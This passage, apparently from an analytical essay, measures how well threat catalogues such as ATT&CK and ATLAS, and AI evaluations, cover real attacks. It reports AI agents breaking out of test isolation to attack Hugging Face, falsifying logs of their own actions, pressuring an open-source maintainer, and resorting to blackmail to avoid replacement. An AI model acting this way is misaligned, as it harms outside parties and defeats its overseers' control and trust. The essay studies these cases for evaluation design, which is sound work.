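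Mandiant's list also gives some idea of how much the techniques that MITRE listed late matter now. It has no entry for forged login tokens, repeated login prompts or break-ins over Wi-Fi, and deleting mailbox records appears in 0.2% of investigations. ClickFix, which tricks victims into pasting commands, appears in 1.2%. That is surprisingly low, given that Mandiant also says dozens of groups adopted it during the year. Many of those groups specialise in breaking in and passing access to others, so they may have used ClickFix before the part of the attack that Mandiant was called in to investigate. The clearest exception to these low figures is rearranging a victim's hierarchy of cloud accounts, which Mandiant found in 4.6% of investigations.

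### Weighting coverage by use

A defender can allow for these differences by counting each technique in proportion to its use:

weighted coverage = total use of the covered techniques / total use of all the techniques

The example below takes five techniques with their shares from Mandiant's list and two invented products.

| Technique | Share of investigations | Product A has a rule | Product B has a rule |
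|---|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 45.9% | Yes | No |
| Data Staged | 39.6% | Yes | No |
| OS Credential Dumping | 13.6% | No | Yes |
| Process Injection | 1.0% | No | Yes |
| Screen Capture | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| **Plain coverage of the five** | | 40% | 60% |
| **Weighted coverage of the five** | | 85% | 15% |

The shares add up to 100.6. Product A's two techniques account for 85.5 of that and product B's three account for 15.1, so B has a better plain score but a much worse weighted score.

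Weighting also puts catalogue gaps and defence gaps on the same scale. Let C be the weighted coverage of listed steps and p the step rate. If no unlisted step ever triggers a rule, the share of steps that the defence doesn't address is

p + (1 − p) × (1 − C)

With C at 60% and p at 2%, the total gap is 41.2%, of which the catalogue gap contributes two percentage points and the defence gap 39.2. Even if p were 10%, near the top of the strict range for the two backtested campaigns, the defence gap would still be 36 points out of 46. Data Staged, which means gathering stolen files in one place before removing them, makes up 3.8% of the technique use Mandiant recorded. Having no rule for it leaves a firm with about the same weighted gap as facing 40 unlisted techniques that each appear in 1% of intrusions.

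A weighted score can mislead for several reasons. Encrypting a firm's files does far more damage than listing them, but it gets less weight because it appears in fewer investigations (17.7% against 33.5%). The weights also go out of date: Scheduled Task/Job, the most common technique in the Center's previous report, fell out of the top 15 in the next, along with six others. Splunk points out that the techniques that dominate their tactics are exceptionally broad, so a product can get the full weight of Command and Scripting Interpreter with a single rule for PowerShell, even though the technique also includes Python, JavaScript and the ordinary Windows command line.

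### Why one unlisted step seldom decides the outcome

An attacker who uses one new method still has to carry out the rest of the attack, and most of those steps are in the catalogue. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) examines three attacks on software that many organisations depend on: SolarWinds, the attacks on the Log4j logging library, and the back door in the compression tool XZ Utils. They began differently, but each involved at least 34 ATT&CK techniques. In a smaller example, Volexity noticed the hackers who came in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi, even though that method had no catalogue entry of its own.

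Suppose a defence has the same chance d of catching each listed step, independently of the others. If m listed steps come before the damage, the chance of catching at least one of them in time is

1 − (1 − d)^m

If one of those steps is unlisted and can't be caught, m falls by one.

| Steps before the damage | Chance of catching each listed step | Caught if all are listed | Caught if one is unlisted | Cost of the unlisted step |
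|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 61% | 4 points |
| 3 | 25% | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 19% | 8 points |

If one step of a ten-step intrusion is missing from the catalogue, the firm would gain far more by raising its chance of catching a listed step from 10% to 25% than by learning about the missing one. This is the best reason not to worry too much about gaps in the catalogue.

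Actual detection is worse than the first row suggests. In 2025 only 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves. Outsiders such as the police told another 34%, and the remaining 14% heard from the attackers, usually through a ransom note. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days by then. Mandiant's cases exclude attacks that a product stopped at once, so they make defenders look worse than they are. But they show that a victim can fail to notice an intrusion that includes ten listed techniques.

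### Where the argument breaks down

The formula assumes that defenders monitor every system where the steps take place. A group that Mandiant calls UNC5807 and links to China broke into network equipment at telecommunications companies, much of which can't run detection software. It used the equipment's own tools to copy passing traffic, then used unencrypted passwords from that traffic to reach other systems. ATT&CK lists all of this behaviour, but detection rules on staff laptops couldn't catch it because it didn't happen there. In other cases, spies cloned a victim's virtual machines, including the servers that control logins, and took passwords from the copies while they were switched off, so the security software on them raised no alert. Ransomware groups likewise encrypt virtual machines from the hypervisor, the software that runs them, and Mandiant finds that firms often leave hypervisor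 logs out of central monitoring.

An attack may also be over before a later step can give it away. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another doing the damage. According to Mandiant, the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. Defenders alerted to a break-in used to have hours to respond before the hand-over. Thefts from online services can be shorter still. In 2025 one group stole access tokens from a software provider and used them to download data from its customers. The group then searched the data for more passwords on its own machines, where the customers couldn't see the activity. Such an attack resembles the three-step rows of the table, in which one unlisted step harms the defender much more than in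 longer attacks.

Other listed techniques look like ordinary work. Mandiant found PowerShell in 24% of investigations and Remote Desktop, the standard Windows tool for controlling another computer, in 22%. Administrators routinely use both. If they run PowerShell 1,000 times a day and an attacker runs it ten times, 99% of the alerts from a rule that flags every use will be false. Carbon Black's rule for detecting attackers who erase Windows logs has to exempt legitimate programs that also erase them. North Korean IT workers hired under false identities are an extreme case because they log in with accounts their employer gave them. They went undetected for a median of 122 days. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a project, Ambiguous Techniques, on how to recognise malicious intent behind actions that seem harmless.

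These failures are correlated with catalogue gaps. UNC5221, another group that Mandiant links to China, exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. It also worked from devices without monitoring, deleted its traces and logged in with valid passwords. A group that can find an unlisted way in is often good at hiding its listed steps too, so the argument that a defender can catch an intruder at one of many other steps is weakest for the attackers most likely to use something new. The argument is much stronger for an ordinary criminal who borrows one new technique and then uses familiar ones.

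### Correcting a list against incidents

Defenders can use reports of past attacks to find gaps in defences as well as in the catalogue. Hamer and colleagues did this with a mapping that lists, for each ATT&CK technique, the security tasks that should make it harder to use. The 73 tasks come from ten government and industry frameworks for software suppliers.

Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, used four methods to build the first version of the mapping between techniques and tasks. One method asked a language model about each pair. The four methods agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, so the researchers kept a link only if at least three methods found it. The resulting mapping, released in July 2025, covered 94 of 203 techniques.

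They then compared the mapping with what attackers had done. Their 106 reports on SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils described 114 techniques, and the mapping had no task for at least 42 of them (37%). All 42 were in ATT&CK, so the gap was in the mapping rather than the catalogue. In August 2026 they released a version that added these techniques, after two researchers had separately judged 437 possible links and agreed on all but 26. The mapping now covers 136 techniques.

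Adding the 42 techniques brought only one new task into the mapping. Nearly all the defences needed were already there, but nobody had linked them to those techniques. A firm that used the first version to set priorities might have ranked some tasks too low, though a firm that carried out all 73 tasks would have lost little.

More seriously, the reports also showed that all ten frameworks lacked three useful tasks, which Hamer and colleagues identify in *Closing the Chain*. One concerns keeping open-source projects sustainable, which matters because the XZ Utils attacker got in through the project's maintainers. A supplier could have completed every task in all ten frameworks and remained exposed.

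The 106 reports cover just three attacks, all famous, so the corrected mapping fits those three better than it will fit later attacks. Sixty-seven techniques still have no task mapped to them. The researchers also used ATT&CK's existing labels, so the comparison couldn't reveal techniques missing from the catalogue.

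## Testing the threat lists behind AI evaluations in the same way

Researchers can check the threat lists behind AI safety tests against their revision histories and later incidents, as they can with ATT&CK. But investigators have documented far fewer AI incidents than network intrusions, so these checks provide examples with known dates but not a per-step rate of missing techniques.

### The lists that testers start from

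People testing whether outsiders can attack an AI system, for instance by making a company's chatbot reveal private data, usually start from MITRE's ATLAS or OWASP's lists. ATLAS is organized into tactics and techniques, like ATT&CK. OWASP's best-known AI list has only ten entries, which cover the main risks in applications built on language models.

Testers who ask whether a model could help someone break into a network tend to take the stages of an attack from ATT&CK or a similar scheme. AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which name the risks serious enough to delay or restrict a model's release, in a few very broad categories such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. A company tests its new models against these categories and reports the results in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

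Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, pointed out that lists of attack methods deal only with adversaries and leave out harm that no attacker intended. They also found that ATLAS had little on the most advanced models, and recommended a separate list of ways to use AI against other people's systems. More than two years later, that list was still partly a plan. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, says that one of the 2026 goals of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense is to identify malicious uses of AI. That October, ATT&CK gained MITRE's first group of techniques for attacks that target or use AI.

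### A cyber evaluation built from attack stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built such a test. The test uses the stages of an existing scheme, the Cyberattack Chain, by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the tools), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as stealing data.

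Google's threat analysts had recorded more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by groups from over 20 countries. To choose which attacks to study, Rodriguez and colleagues combined these records with a public database of major incidents and Mandiant's records of breaches. They looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to become easier with AI, and chose seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a target with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection, zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page).

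For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that took an attacker the most time, effort or skill. They reasoned that AI would change attacks most by making a demanding stage much easier. To compare how demanding the stages were in past attacks, they used Mandiant's data and asked experts for estimates. They then took 50 tasks that tested the bottleneck skills from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so that the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each task, the model had 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

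The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. That score doesn't indicate how well the models of late 2026 would do. The evaluation's design is more useful here, because it shows where threats on a list can be left out of the test.

The tasks seem to leave out some techniques central to the seven chosen attack types. The paper's table of representative techniques has 32 entries, eight of them under exploitation, more than under any other stage. Phishing, denial of service and ransomware are among the chosen attack types, but the table has no entry for phishing, flooding a target with traffic or encrypting a victim's files. The table is only a selection, so the tasks may have covered more. But Rodriguez and colleagues describe three kinds of task (exploiting flaws,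 evading detection and attacking a simulated network), and none obviously requires the model to deceive a person.

The list of seven attack types also omits attacks through a supplier, as in SolarWinds, although NotPetya, one of the examples under malware, spread that way. The types differ in level of detail, and some overlap. For example, an SQL injection that exploits an undiscovered flaw is also a zero-day attack. Choosing from recorded misuse favours whatever attackers had already asked a chatbot to do, which in this dataset included researching known flaws and making scam emails more persuasive. The requirement that AI should make the attack easier is more forward-looking, but it depends on a forecast.

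Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their list as it ages, and compare it to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They also criticise other evaluations for concentrating on exploitation and neglecting reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. Their results give this some support, since a test made up only of exploitation tasks would have missed what Gemini did best. It succeeded in 40% of the tests of staying hidden but only 6.25% of those of exploiting flaws, although these groups of tasks are small (6.25% could be one in 16).

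### What the revision histories show

The table below gives the main changes to ATLAS, two OWASP lists and OpenAI's safety framework, which the company calls its Preparedness Framework.

| List | Date | Added | Dropped or redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | June 2021 | Launch of the public website, with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques | |
| ATLAS | October 2023 | Jailbreaks, extraction of a model's hidden instructions, misuse of plug-ins | |
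| ATLAS | March 2025 | Exploiting names that a model has invented, prompts that copy themselves | |
| ATLAS | September 2025 | 15 entries, mostly on AI agents | Misuse of plug-ins became misuse of an agent's tools |
| ATLAS | February 2026 | Escape to Host, poisoned tools for agents | |
| ATLAS | April 2026 | Phishing with deepfakes | |
| OWASP, language models | August 2023 | First ten risks, with prompt injection at the top | |
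| OWASP, language models | November 2024 | Leaks of hidden instructions, weaknesses in the databases that models search | Insecure plug-ins and model theft lost their own places; overreliance became misinformation |
| OWASP, agents | December 2025 | A separate ten, including Rogue Agents | |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | |
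| OpenAI | April 2025 | AI self-improvement, plus five categories for further research, such as "undermining safeguards" | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological risks moved to the research group; autonomy divided up |

ATLAS has grown much faster than ATT&CK. It had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE, and 140 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a rise of 25% in about two months. ATT&CK's Enterprise domain took three years to grow by 13%. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a single project with more than 45 of the additions up to April 2026 and report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

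As with ATT&CK, there are fewer new methods than entries. Ten of the 15 entries from September 2025 belong to three families, each made up of a technique and its sub-techniques, so the 15 describe about eight kinds of behaviour.

Creation dates can mislead too. MITRE (2021) imported 14 of the 16 tactics in the 2021 version of ATLAS from version 9 of ATT&CK, which had only 14, so Lateral Movement must have been included. But the current data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), dates that tactic to 27 October 2025. It dates Command and Control to April 2024, and Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023. MITRE had evidently removed all four and later put them back. ATLAS now has 16 tactics, including two specific to AI, and they are almost certainly the same 16 as at its launch. But in September 2025, a tester would have found no heading for an attacker who moves from one AI system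 to another.

Renaming an entry causes the opposite error. The entry on misuse of an agent's tools was created in October 2023, but it then covered chatbot plug-ins. A program that relied on the creation date would count ATLAS as having covered agents since 2023.

Changes to OWASP's list are harder to interpret because it always has ten entries. Adding a risk means removing or merging another, whether or not the old risk has gone away. Model theft, for example, lost its own entry in November 2024, although models could still be stolen. A new version number doesn't necessarily mean that the risks changed either. Version 1.1, published on 16 October 2023, mainly corrected typing errors (OWASP, 2023).

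Changes to a company's framework reflect its judgement more than new discoveries about models. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with that risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had much the same public evidence, so new facts about what models do can't explain both changes.

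### How late the entries came

For some entries, a public demonstration or crime with a known date came before the listing. Earlier cases may exist, so the delays in this table are minimums.

| Method | Public by | Listed | Delay in full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | OWASP, August 2023 | 10 |
| | | ATLAS, October 2023 | 13 |
| | | ATT&CK, October 2026 | 49 |
| Making a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions | February 2023 | ATLAS, October 2023 | 8 |
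| | | OWASP, November 2024 | 21 |
| Registering software packages whose names a model has invented | June 2023 | ATLAS, March 2025 | 21 |
| Prompts that copy themselves from model to model | March 2024 | ATLAS, March 2025 | 12 |
| Phishing with cloned voices or faces | October 2021 | ATLAS, April 2026 | 54 |

Programmers demonstrated prompt injection on Twitter in September 2022, and the software developer Simon Willison named it the same month. Users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions in February 2023. The security company Vulcan Cyber described the trick with invented package names in June 2023, and the researchers Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published a self-copying prompt in March 2024. In October 2021, the press reported a $35 million bank fraud involving cloned voices, which ATLAS cites.

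The ATLAS date for prompt injection is an inference. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* is numbered AML.T0051, just before a run of entries that MITRE created on 25 October 2023. Two weeks later, MITRE (2023) announced new techniques for language models and cited two cases of prompt injection from that year.

The median delay for the five ATLAS entries is 13 months, close to the listing lag of 16.5 months for the ATT&CK sample. But most of these delays start at a demonstration rather than an attack. ATLAS accepts methods that have worked only in research, so it can list them before any criminal tries them. By ATT&CK's standard, the entry for the self-copying prompt came early, because MITRE grades it "Demonstrated", which means a red team or similar exercise has shown it working but no real attacker is known to have used it.

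The grades need checking. MITRE gives deepfake phishing its lowest grade, "Feasible", which is meant for methods shown only in research, but the entry describes a series of real frauds. A researcher who used the grades to count real attacks would miss these frauds.

Company frameworks can list threats even earlier, because companies try to anticipate harm when they write them. OpenAI listed model autonomy in December 2023, when AI agents could do little without help. But it added a category for models that undermine safeguards four months after Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published experiments in which several models tried to disable their own oversight.

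### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure is approximate because METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

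Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was running its own cyber tests. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical account, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI told Out-Law that it knew of no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, and that nobody had told them to stay off the internet.

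UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Whether it was new to the threat lists depends on the level of detail used in the comparison. The table compares six kinds of behaviour from the two incidents with what companies and list-makers had published beforehand.

| Conduct | Closest description before July 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Going outside the intended limits when a task can't be solved | OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, September 2024 | Named in particular |
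| Breaking into an outside organisation during a test | ATLAS, Escape to Host; OWASP, Rogue Agents | Broader category only |
| Large-scale cooperation among agents meant to be isolated | OWASP, Rogue Agents | Broader category only |
| Falsifying records of its own actions | OpenAI's "undermining safeguards" | Broader category only |
| Offering malicious code to a real project without being asked to | ATT&CK, Supply Chain Compromise; OWASP, Rogue Agents | Broader category only |
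| Deceiving and pressuring a real person on its own initiative | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Broader category only |

The o1 system card is the closest match. It describes a security test with a broken task. The model looked around OpenAI's test infrastructure, found another way in and got the answer from there. OpenAI had therefore publicly described, almost two years earlier, how a model given an impossible task might go beyond its intended environment. The card did not describe an attack on another company or hundreds of agents working together.

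The Claude Opus 4 card reported that the model would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being replaced. This is a weaker match for what happened to the maintainer, because the victim was invented and the scenario left the model few other options. A real precedent also occurred outside the system cards in February 2026, when a volunteer who maintains a popular Python library rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. Anthropic (2026) calls that case "a real-world warning sign".

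ATLAS and ATT&CK had labels for several of the acts, but their entries describe what an adversary does, and in July nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or the open-source project. Ee and colleagues identified this limitation in 2023. OWASP's Rogue Agents category doesn't have this limitation, since it covers agents that depart from their intended purpose, but it would also cover almost any other harm an agent did on its own.

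On the strict reading, the published lists and cards had included one of the six kinds of conduct, and on the lenient reading all six. The strict figure depends on how finely the coder divides the incidents. A coder who counted cooperation and falsified records as parts of a single attempt to cheat would get a different fraction. Some of the missing conduct was already public knowledge. Hammond and colleagues had named collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents could fail in their February 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. METR itself had judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

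The testers did not plan for the conduct, even where somebody had described it. AISI had a separate programme for testing whether models misbehave. One of its studies, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), examined sabotage of safety research and listed the limited range of scenarios among its weaknesses. AISI describes such tests as "still nascent". Its cyber testers did not instruct the models to avoid deceiving outsiders. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models that had been through alignment training.

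The lists also focus on what a model might do after release, but in both cases the harm came from the evaluation itself. Anthropic found four other incidents in tests built by an outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but had it by mistake. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the incidents of 2026 had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. Testers could have prevented much of the damage by monitoring the agents, even without a better list.

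In August, AISI still couldn't say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks in replays. In an assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". These findings make it harder to treat the case as one where the agent mistook real targets for simulated ones, a mistake no threat list would need to cover.

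### How far the comparison with intrusions holds

Maintainers of the AI lists, like those of ATT&CK, add many entries only after a public case, split and rename old ones, and fit new behaviour into broad categories where they can. A researcher therefore has to check the AI lists with the same care.

The evidence behind the lists is much weaker, though. ATLAS had 42 case studies in November 2025, far fewer than the hundreds of groups and pieces of software that ATT&CK describes. Some of the 42 are not real attacks, since the additions by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) include realistic red-team exercises. There is also no equivalent of an incident responder's yearly caseload to sample. Calculating a miss rate from the two July incidents would repeat the mistake of judging ATT&CK by SolarWinds.

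AI systems also change more between releases than office networks do. A technique for stealing passwords from Windows may work for a decade, but ATLAS needed entries on plug-ins in 2023 and on agents' memory and tools in 2025 because the products had changed. A *MITRE ATLAS* summary reports seven new techniques from one investigation of OpenClaw in February 2026. The same product can also behave differently after retraining. UK AISI found that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, but that more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often. It thinks the details of training matter a great deal. A list based on how last year's models misbehaved may therefore be a poor guide to this year's models, a problem with no close parallel in ATT&CK.

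All this suggests that AI lists are less complete than ATT&CK. A counterargument is that broad categories are less likely to miss anything. Ee and colleagues argue that organising safety work by function, such as governance or protection against insiders, gives some resilience against unknown threats as well as known ones. OpenAI's autonomy category, for example, was broad enough to include conduct that nobody saw until two and a half years later. ATLAS's entry on jailbreaks is similarly broad. It lists nine common strategies and several automated ones, and MITRE has added methods published in 2024 and 2026 without creating a new technique.

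Both views can be right, because they concern different levels of detail. A broad category helps people decide who is responsible for a risk and whether to spend money on it. It helps much less with writing a test, which has to put a particular model in a particular situation. Ee and colleagues concede that it can be hard to evaluate how well work based on a functional approach covers actual threats. A tester who had "autonomy" on the list in June 2026 could have run dozens of autonomy tests without once giving a group of agents an impossible task and a way to reach each other.

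## Stating how much an AI evaluation covers

A company that has run dozens of autonomy tests can truthfully say it has covered autonomy, but readers can't check that claim or learn much from it. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed how companies and researchers used AI red-teaming, concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", and drew up a bank of questions to guide future red-teaming. Claims about coverage need similar questions and some arithmetic.

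### What the claim should contain

An outsider can check a claim that gives the following information:

1. the threat list, its version and date, and how finely it divides attacks
2. the model version and the safeguards in place during the test
3. the share of the list's entries that the testers tried
4. the same share weighted by expected use or harm, with the source of the weights
5. how hard the testers tried, including the number of attempts, their tools and access, and how many known weaknesses they found
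6. an allowance for attacks that the list lacks, with the reason for its size

A company's report that its testers "covered the main cyber risks" of a chatbot would be more informative if it gave figures, such as the invented ones here. The testers tried 60 of the 80 techniques in the January version of a named list, and those 60 account for 80% of recorded use. To measure their skill, the testers also searched a copy of the system in which colleagues had planted 20 weaknesses, and found 18. The company assumes that 10% of relevant attacks use methods missing from the list.

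These numbers combine into one estimate:

share caught = (1 − p) × C × d

The share of working attacks that the tests would have revealed is (1 − p) × C × d, where p is the unlisted share of relevant attacks, C is the weighted coverage of the listed ones, and d is the chance that a test finds a real weakness of the kind it looks for. For the chatbot, this is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 65%. Of every 100 attacks that would work against it, the tests would have missed about 35. Ten of these use unlisted methods, 18 use listed methods that nobody tested, and seven exploit weaknesses that the testers looked for and missed.

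An evaluation with a 65% chance of catching each weakness will probably miss at least one if the system has several independent weaknesses. With five, the chance of finding all of them is 0.648^5, or 11%.

The formula treats every unlisted attack as missed, which understates the coverage of a red team that improvises. If improvising catches a fifth of the unlisted attacks, total coverage rises by two points to 67%.

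### Which number matters most

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were. The worse values are invented too.

| Number changed | Worse value | Share caught | Perfect value | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted share, p (10%) | 30% | 50% | 0% | 72% |
| Weighted coverage, C (80%) | 40% | 32% | 100% | 81% |
| Chance of finding a weakness, d (90%) | 30% | 22% | 100% | 72% |

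Testing the rest of the list would help most, adding 16 points, while completing the list would add only seven. But the biggest danger is that d is much lower than the testers think, because AI models can answer the same request differently each time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, one attempt has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. That chance rises to about 40% with 50 attempts and 95% with 300.

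Planted weaknesses give some evidence about d, but 18 out of 20 is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which would put the share caught between 50% and 70%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them first.

Weighted coverage has the best evidence, at least for network attacks, where incident responders publish how often they see each technique. The unlisted share has only a little evidence. In two famous intrusions, about 2% of steps used unlisted techniques on the lenient reading and 6 to 11% on the strict one, but no comparable rate exists for attacks on AI systems or misuse of them. An evaluator who doesn't plant weaknesses usually has to guess d, the number that can distort the estimate most.

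The choice of weights can also change the result a lot. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement between machines made up only 0.7% of what banned users did with Claude. The accounts that used it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a marker of a high-risk actor. An evaluation that tested everything except lateral movement would cover 99.3% of techniques weighted by use. If each instance of lateral movement did 30 times as much harm as the average of the rest (an invented ratio), coverage weighted by harm would be about 83%.

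Data on chatbot misuse can't simply replace data on intrusions, either. Guru and colleagues saw relatively few attacks on cloud infrastructure or on Kerberos, the system that issues login tickets in many company networks, although real attackers often target both.

### What Microsoft's red team found

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. For each attack, the team records the system, the person it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. It matches the techniques to ATT&CK or ATLAS where it can.

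Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies list ten uses of techniques, and nine have a catalogue number. The exception is role-playing, in which testers talked to a chatbot while posing as a user in distress. One in ten happens to equal the invented allowance above, but it isn't an estimate of p, because the five cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's lessons.

Some of the nine matches are also very loose. To look for gender bias, the team prompted an image generator 50 times for each of several scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss. The only technique listed is access to the model through its programming interface, which describes how the testers reached the model but not the bias. In another case, the team found a request forgery flaw in a video-processing service and filed it under Exploit Public-Facing Application, the same broad entry that covers GTG-1002's break-in.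 A strict coder would count both cases as lacking an entry of their own.

Several of the eight lessons in Bullwinkel and colleagues affect how to state an evaluation's coverage. The researchers advise testers to start from the harm a system could do and work back to possible attacks, partly because standard benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already defined. They also advise testers to consider what the model can do. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, doesn't need tests with instructions hidden in base64, so catalogue entries for that technique shouldn't count for or against the evaluation's coverage.

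Automated tools let the team try many more attacks, but people still have to choose which risks to test and judge answers in specialised fields. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the work ever to be complete. They cite research showing that a long enough prompt can draw out any answer a model has some chance of giving. They therefore aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. This is a good reason to report how much effort each successful attack took, as well as how many attacks the testers tried.

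### What a log of successful attacks can show

A red team's log can also help estimate how many kinds of attack the team has yet to find. Suppose a log contains 500 successful attacks, and 12 kinds of attack appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 12/500, or 2.4%. If another six kinds appear exactly twice, the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 4.3%.

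Automated tools can make this estimate far too low. Suppose 400 of the 500 successes come from a program that reworded a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). Counting them as one attack leaves 101 successes. The jailbreak is then one of 13 kinds of attack that appear only once, so the estimate is 13/101, or 13%. A team that publishes a discovery rate should therefore say what it counted as a separate attack.

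The estimate describes attacks by the same team with the same habits on the same system. It no longer applies once the developer adds fixes for the known kinds of attack. If all the fixes work, every later success must be of a new kind, so the chance that the next success is of a new kind is 100% rather than 2.4%. Attackers who learn of the fixes will also put more effort into methods that the red team didn't try.

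### When a test finds no failures

The rule of three applies when a test finds no failures. If a model fails at a rate q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The limit is about 10% with 30 trials, 1% with 300, and 0.1% with 3,000. The earlier limit of one in 4,600 for Anthropic's 13,873 observations comes from the same rule.

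OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a test with no failures. OpenAI built the test after the July attack on Hugging Face to measure whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The improvement is clearly large, but a reader needs the number of trials to judge how close to zero the true rate is. The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 situations with ten small variations each, the upper limit on the true rate could be nearer 10% than 1%.

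Even a low upper limit on the failure rate may not reassure a company whose attackers can keep trying. A test with no failures in 1,000 trials is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts, and the rule of three does not limit that attacker's chance of success.

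The rule also stops applying when the model or its safeguards change. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026), describes tests of several variants of one model that differed only in their safeguards. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. Within those three weeks, a company that reported only "the model refused" or "the model complied" could have been right about one variant and wrong about another.

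### Forecasting rare behaviour

A chatbot may answer billions of requests, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale from a small test in which none appeared. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular harmful answer, not just whether it did so once.

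The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts in a fairly regular way. In an invented example, the most effective of 100 prompts works once in 10^6 attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most effective of 10,000 prompts will work about once in 460 attempts, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, they fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

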